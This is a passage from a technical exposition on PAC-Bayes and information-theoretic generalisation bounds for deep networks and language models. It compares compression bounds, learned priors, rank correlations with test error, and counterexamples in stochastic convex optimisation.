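Virtual noise works even from a fixed starting point, and it doesn't restrict the step size. But it bounds only the average gap over data sets, and its terms involve the population loss, which we must estimate from other data. The initialisation method bounds the gap for the model we actually trained, using only its training data. But it requires small steps, a starting distribution with a density, and a twice-differentiable training loss, which generally excludes ReLU networks.

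The virtual-noise and initialisation methods also measure flatness differently. With virtual noise, the penalty includes only the curvature around the final weights, and the rest of the path matters through the gradients. A run that crosses a sharp region and ends in a flat one can therefore have a small penalty. The initialisation method adds up curvature over the whole run, so time spent in a sharp region counts equally whether it comes early or late. Negative curvature lowers the total because neighbouring runs spread apart there.

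## How loose the bounds are in practice and in principle

Much of the looseness so far came from estimating a KL divergence that nobody can compute exactly, through the slack in the decay argument or the tiny log-Sobolev constants of non-convex losses. Researchers get the lowest published bounds for neural networks by choosing a posterior whose KL divergence has a formula, then training or compressing the network until the divergence is small. However, the bound covers the resulting network, which can perform much worse than the one ordinary training gives.

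### Training a network for its own bound

In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained the first non-vacuous bound for a deep network. They trained the network on a two-class version of MNIST with SGD and replaced each weight with a Gaussian centred near the trained value. Then they adjusted the means and variances by gradient descent to minimise the PAC-Bayes bound. They chose the width of the Gaussian prior after seeing the data and used a union bound over the possible widths to account for this choice.

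The variances matter most to the KL divergence. Narrowing a weight's posterior to 1% of the prior's standard deviation adds 4.1 nats, and doing this for every weight in a network the size of Inception adds 6.8 million nats. The bound is therefore useful only if the loss is flat enough for most weights to tolerate a lot of noise. Dziugaite and Roy's bound on the error of a randomised network was 16.1%, and the network's test error was 3.4%.

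Learning the prior from data then tightened the bounds further. Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues (2021) trained the prior on one part of the data and computed the bound on the rest, which gave bounds of 11% on MNIST, 38% on Fashion-MNIST and 23% on CIFAR-10. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues combined a learned prior with training to minimise the bound and reached 1.5% on MNIST and 16.7% on CIFAR-10. With a prior that used no data, their bounds were 21.7% and 90%.

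### Compressing the network

A prior can also favour networks with short descriptions. One such prior gives each network a probability of roughly $2^{-l}$, where $l$ is the length in bits of its compressed file in a format fixed in advance. A posterior concentrated on one network has a KL divergence of at most $l\ln2+2\ln l$ from this prior. The divergence is finite because the prior is discrete.

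*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) applied this idea to networks that had been trained and compressed with a standard pipeline. The error bounds were below 100% on ImageNet, a set of about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, but the paper calls them "far from tight".

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, compress much harder. They write the weights as $\theta_0+Pv$, where $\theta_0$ is a random starting point, $P$ is a fixed random matrix and $v$ is a short vector, and they train only $v$. They round its entries to a few learned values and encode the result. A longer $v$ fits the data better but takes more bits, so they pick the length that gives the best bound. These are the bounds on the error, in per cent:

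| Data set | Compression, 2018 | Lotfi and colleagues, prior without data | Lotfi and colleagues, prior learned on part of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 46 | 11.6 | 1.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 91.6 | 32.8 | 10.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 58.2 | 16.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 94.6 | 44.4 |
| ImageNet | 96.5 | 93.5 | 40.9 |

For comparison, the ordinarily trained Inception network in the random-label experiments had a test error of about 14% on CIFAR-10.

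Part of the looseness comes from the compressed networks' training error, which can be inferred from their file sizes and bounds. The best MNIST network takes up 0.38 KB, or about 2,200 nats. With 60,000 examples, a KL divergence of that size gives the reported bound of 11.6% only if the network misclassifies about 4% of its training digits. On ImageNet, a 46.3 KB network has a bound of 94.1%, which implies a training error of roughly 74%. The 2018 paper considered compressing a network with 10% training error and 30% test error to 30 KiB, which would give a bound of about 32%. Compression has since come close to that size, but with a far higher training error.

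Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, criticise these bounds on similar grounds. In their experiments, the training error of the compressed network rises with the number of examples and follows its test error, while the KL divergence hardly changes. They conclude that the bounds are tight mainly because of this error, and that their tightness reflects the compression scheme more than the reasons the original network generalises.

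But the bounds do depend on structure in the data. On CIFAR-10, Lotfi and colleagues get better bounds for a convolutional network than for a fully connected one with the same number of parameters, and the advantage disappears when they shuffle the pixels. With shuffled labels, every bound is 100%, as the random-label test requires. Full-batch training gives almost the same bounds as SGD (11.2% against 11.55% on MNIST), so minibatch noise can't explain why these networks are compressible.

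*Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) reports MNIST certificates of 8.8–9.4% for deep convolutional networks whose test error is 0.8–1.0%, in experiments with up to 4.2 million parameters. In the same experiments, the classical bounds on the weights become vacuous from about 100,000 parameters. Training on random labels would be a good check on this method, because networks of this size can fit them and a valid certificate would have to rise to about 90%.

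Even 8.8% is much looser than the bound a test set gives. If a network misclassifies 1% of 10,000 held-out digits, the inverted bound for a single fixed model puts its true error below 1.3% with 95% confidence.

### Language models

A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, and its usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right one. This loss has no upper limit, so Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, mix the model's prediction with a small amount of uniform guessing. They treat each document as one independent example and train GPT-2 models in a compressed form. The table gives results for the model with 124 million parameters, in bits per token:

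| | Compressed model | Original model | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound | 12.12 | 70.76 | 15.62 |
| Validation loss | 10.53 | 4.35 | 15.62 |

The bound for the compressed model is only 1.6 bits above its validation loss, but the model predicts poorly. Its validation loss of 10.53 bits corresponds to a typical probability of 0.07% for the right token, compared with 4.9% for the original model. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that the compressed model often writes ungrammatical text.

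A data set contains far more tokens than documents. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) counts every token as an example, using a tail bound for sequences in which each term can depend on the earlier ones. With that many examples, storing the weights at two to four bits each compresses a model enough to give a non-vacuous bound. This works for models as large as LLaMA2-70B, which writes good text, without changing their training.

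We can estimate the size of the bound for a model with 70 billion weights stored at 2 bits each, which come to $9.7\times10^{10}$ nats. Dividing this by $2n$, where $n$ is 1.2 trillion tokens, and taking the square root gives 0.20. If the model's predictions are mixed with 1% uniform guessing over a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the loss can vary by about 21.6 bits, so the bound is about 4.3 bits above the training loss. This is informative, since random guessing gives a loss of 15 bits, but a gap of 4.3 bits would be enormous in practice.

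The token-level bound also covers only the average loss when we redraw the next token after a context from the data set, not the loss on new contexts. Lotfi and colleagues reply that an approximation of this quantity correlates at 97.9% with the accuracy of GPT-2 models on other tasks. But that comparison involves only a few models, whose accuracy improves with size, so many other quantities would correlate equally well.

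*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) studies how such bounds change as models grow. Under the usual rule for allocating computing power, the number of parameters per token stays constant. The variance of the loss and the error from rounding the weights both fall with scale, so a tail bound that uses the variance becomes tighter for larger models.

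The generalisation error of fine-tuning is easier to bound because fine-tuning changes an existing model only slightly. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) computes certificates for fine-tuned judge models, including Llama Guard. The most compact adaptations gave the tightest certificates on all four benchmarks, and test error generally changed only modestly.

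### What a learned prior explains

The tightest bounds for images all depend on a prior learned from much of the data. Lotfi and colleagues argue that such bounds explain little. When they learned the prior on a large part of the data, the best posterior was almost the same as the prior, so the KL divergence was close to zero. The bound then amounts to a test of the prior on held-out examples, with a worse constant. With 10,000 held-out examples and a million weights, their formula adds 3.7 percentage points to the held-out error, while Hoeffding's inequality for a single fixed model adds 1.2.

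Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025), in *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?*, checked fourteen published certificates from Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues. For thirteen of them, treating the second part of the data as a test set for the prior gave a better guarantee.

There is also a good argument for learning the prior from part of the data. With a prior chosen without data, the KL divergence includes changes that have nothing to do with overfitting. In the earlier one-parameter example, the KL divergence from $N(0,1)$ was 2.31, but only 0.34 of it was information about the particular data set. Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues showed that the best learned prior is the average posterior given the first part of the data, which plays the same role as $\bar\rho$. If the KL divergence from this prior is small, the second part of the data changed the model little beyond what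 the first part already predicted. This is a property of the algorithm, and unlike a test set, the second part can still improve the model.

The bound therefore explains only the second stage of training. This is more informative when that stage involves real learning. Lotfi and colleagues lower their error bound on CIFAR-10 from 58.2% to 35.1% by starting from a network trained on ImageNet, and their prior does not depend on the CIFAR-10 images.

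Picard-Weibel and colleagues prove that, for most PAC-Bayes bounds, the best achievable value depends only on how training error is distributed under the prior. Two problems with the same distribution therefore have the same best bound, even if their networks are different. A good bound then requires a prior that already gives enough probability to good networks, and the theorem doesn't explain why a prior chosen without data does so.

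They calculate that Catoni's bound can certify an error of 1.5% from 60,000 examples only if the prior gives a probability of at least about $5\times10^{-12}$ to networks with a training error below about 1.7%. This condition is demanding, because even a prior that perfectly sorted the digits into 20 clusters and then labelled the clusters at random would give such networks a probability of only $2\times10^{-20}$. But most of the difficulty comes from using a bound that shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. With the inverted bound, a posterior with zero training error needs a prior probability of only about $10^{-390}$. The cluster prior easily meets this condition, but a prior that guesses each label independently at random still fails, because it gives a probability below $10^{-50{,}000}$.

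### Do the bounds rank models correctly?

A bound that is ten times too large could still be useful if it were lower for models that generalise better. In 2019 Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues compared more than 40 measures on over 10,000 trained networks. They scored each measure with a version of Kendall's rank correlation that changes one training setting at a time, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is a random one. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) reports that a PAC-Bayes measure in this comparison, which combines the size of the weights with their tolerance to random noise, scored 0.360. A similar measure based on the worst perturbation instead of a random one scored 0.398. The two measures therefore ordered about 68% and 70% of pairs correctly.

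Flatness predicted generalisation better than weight norms and margins in that study, but later results are less favourable. *Rényi Sharpness* (Zhang, Sun and Liu, 2025) lists several studies in which flatness correlated weakly with generalisation or failed to predict it, including one on modern architectures. One known problem is that curvature depends on how the weights are scaled. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged, but the curvature falls by a factor of 100 in the first layer and rises by the same factor in the second.

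Zhang, Sun and Liu propose a measure that avoids this problem. They divide the eigenvalues of a layer's matrix of second derivatives by their sum and compute the Rényi entropy of the result. This entropy measures how evenly the curvature is spread over directions, and it isn't a Rényi divergence between posterior and prior. They report that the measure correlates strongly with generalisation, but their bounds contain unspecified constants and so don't yield certificates. The measure also doesn't change if all the curvatures grow by the same factor.

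Zhang and Louis test whether measures change when they shouldn't. With ResNet-50 on Fashion-MNIST, switching from SGD to the Adam optimiser at the same learning rate changed one popular norm from about $10^5$ to about $10^{-1}$, although the test error barely changed. The PAC-Bayes measure from the 2019 study was steadier, but its values were nearly identical for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, even though these data sets differ in difficulty.

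A different PAC-Bayes bound ranked the three data sets correctly and followed the fall in error as the training set grew. Its KL term is $\ln(1/p)$, where $p$ is the probability that random weights fit the training data. The area under the loss curve levelled off at this value in the earlier two-level example. Zhang and Louis estimate $p$ by treating the network as a Gaussian process, which is accurate for very wide networks. The estimate ignores the optimiser, so the bound can't explain why one way of training generalises better than another. Some researchers see sensitivity to the optimiser as an advantage, because the optimiser affects which solution training finds. Zhang and Louis agree that a measure should change when the predictions change, and object only if it changes when the predictions stay the same.

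Compression bounds also don't consistently reflect the benefit of larger models. On images, the 2022 bounds are better for networks with fewer parameters, although larger networks usually generalise better. For GPT-2, the bound in bits per token is 12.12 for the smallest model and between 11.95 and 12.10 for four larger ones. Lotfi and colleagues take this as evidence that larger models are more compressible, but the differences are at most 1.4% and the largest model doesn't have the lowest bound. Lotfi and colleagues tuned the smallest model most thoroughly, so a fairer comparison might show a clearer advantage for the larger ones.

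A bound computed only from the training set and the trained network cannot be tight in every case. Suppose a network fits its training labels perfectly. The true rule may be the one the network learned, or one that matches it on the training examples but differs elsewhere. The bound is the same in both cases, but the generalisation gap is zero in the first and can be large in the second. Gastpar and colleagues (2023) showed more formally that no such bound can be uniformly tight for overparametrised models. A tighter bound has to use assumptions about the data or the algorithm, and information-theoretic bounds do use the algorithm.

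### Accurate learners that reveal their data

In *stochastic convex optimisation*, the loss on each example is a convex function of the weights with gradient norm at most $L$, and the weights stay in a region of diameter $D$. With $n$ training examples, gradient descent can come within order $LD/\sqrt n$ of the best possible population risk, whatever the number of dimensions. Information-theoretic bounds can nevertheless fail completely in this setting.

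A linear loss is enough to show how the bounds can be loose. Each example is one of the $d$ coordinate directions, chosen uniformly at random. The weights lie in a ball of radius 1, and the loss is minus the weight on the chosen coordinate.

1. **Training.** The gradient of the training loss is the same everywhere, so gradient descent from zero moves in a straight line towards the average of the examples until it reaches the edge of the ball. If $d$ is much larger than $n^2$, the examples are almost certainly all different. The final weights are then $1/\sqrt n$ on the $n$ coordinates that occurred in training and 0 on the rest.
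2. **The gap.** The training loss is $-1/\sqrt n$ and the population loss is $-\sqrt n/d$, which is almost zero. With $n=10{,}000$ and $d=10^{10}$, the gap is 0.01. The population loss is also within $1/\sqrt d$, here 0.00001, of the best possible.
3. **Conditional mutual information.** Someone who has all $2n$ candidate examples can look at which weights are non-zero and tell which examples were in the training set. The information is therefore almost exactly $n\ln2$, the maximum. For a loss between $-1$ and $1$, the bound is 2.35 for every $n$.
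4. **Mutual information.** There are about $\binom dn$ possible outputs, so $I(W;S)$ is about $n\ln(d/n)+n$. The bound is 5.4 in this example and grows like $\sqrt{2\ln d}$. The individual-sample bound fails as well, since $I(W;z_i)\approx\ln(d/n)$.

The bound's failure depends on the dimension. With $d=10$, the weights depend only on how often each of the ten coordinates occurred, so the information is at most $9\ln(10{,}001)\approx83$ nats and the bound is at most 0.13. The bound starts to fail when $d$ is comparable to $n$, as is normal for neural networks.

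The problem in this example is easy to avoid. The loss at any possible output lies between $-1/\sqrt n$ and 0, so a bound scaled to that range would be small. Virtual noise would also avoid it, because it doesn't change a linear loss on average. A learner could even ignore the data and give every coordinate the same weight.

Haghifam and colleagues (2023) found problems on which the bounds for gradient descent don't shrink as $n$ grows, whether they use PAC-Bayes or mutual information, ordinary or conditional, and even with added Gaussian noise. Livni (2023) proved that learners close to the best population risk can need mutual information that grows with the dimension. Attias and colleagues (2024) proved that, on some problems, every learner within $\varepsilon$ of the best risk has a conditional mutual information of at least order $1/\varepsilon^2$. At the best achievable accuracy, $\varepsilon$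 of order $1/\sqrt n$, this is of order $n$, so the bound stays of constant order as $n$ grows. Roughly, the learner has to find a hidden direction using only the training examples, and weights that point towards it also point slightly towards each example.

### Adding stability

Gradient descent generalises on these problems because it is stable. In the linear example, replacing one training example moves the weights by $\sqrt{2/n}$, or 0.014, so the loss on any example changes by at most that much. The information measures how reliably we can tell the two sets of weights apart, not how close they are.

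Wang and Mao have since added stability to the conditional bounds by multiplying the information term by the change in loss when one example changes, instead of by the full range of the loss. One coin flip carries at most $\ln2$ nats, so the bound shrinks with the change in loss even if the weights reveal every training example. Peng and colleagues accept that this resolves the counterexamples, but find the resulting bounds hard to interpret because they involve many different information terms.

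They offer a simpler version, using the same shift of the final weights as in their flatness-based bound. For each example $z_i$, they shift the weights to the average output over redraws of $z_i$, with the other examples held fixed. The shifted weights reveal nothing further about $z_i$, so only the cost of the shift remains:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{gap}]\le\frac{2L}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb{E}\big\|W-\mathbb{E}[W\,|\,\text{all examples except }z_i]\big\|.$$

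In the linear example, this bound is about $2/\sqrt n=0.02$, twice the true gap. For $T$ steps of gradient descent with step size $\eta$, the gap is at most $8L^2\eta\sqrt T+8L^2\eta T/n$. With $T=n^2$ steps of size $D/(Ln^{3/2})$, the bound becomes $16LD/\sqrt n$, which is the right order in any dimension.

This recovers a known stability bound up to a constant, with an information term of exactly zero. Peng and colleagues list this among the limitations of their method. They also extend the idea from gradient descent to accurate learners in general, provided the training loss gets close to its minimum, but they call that result partial and preliminary.
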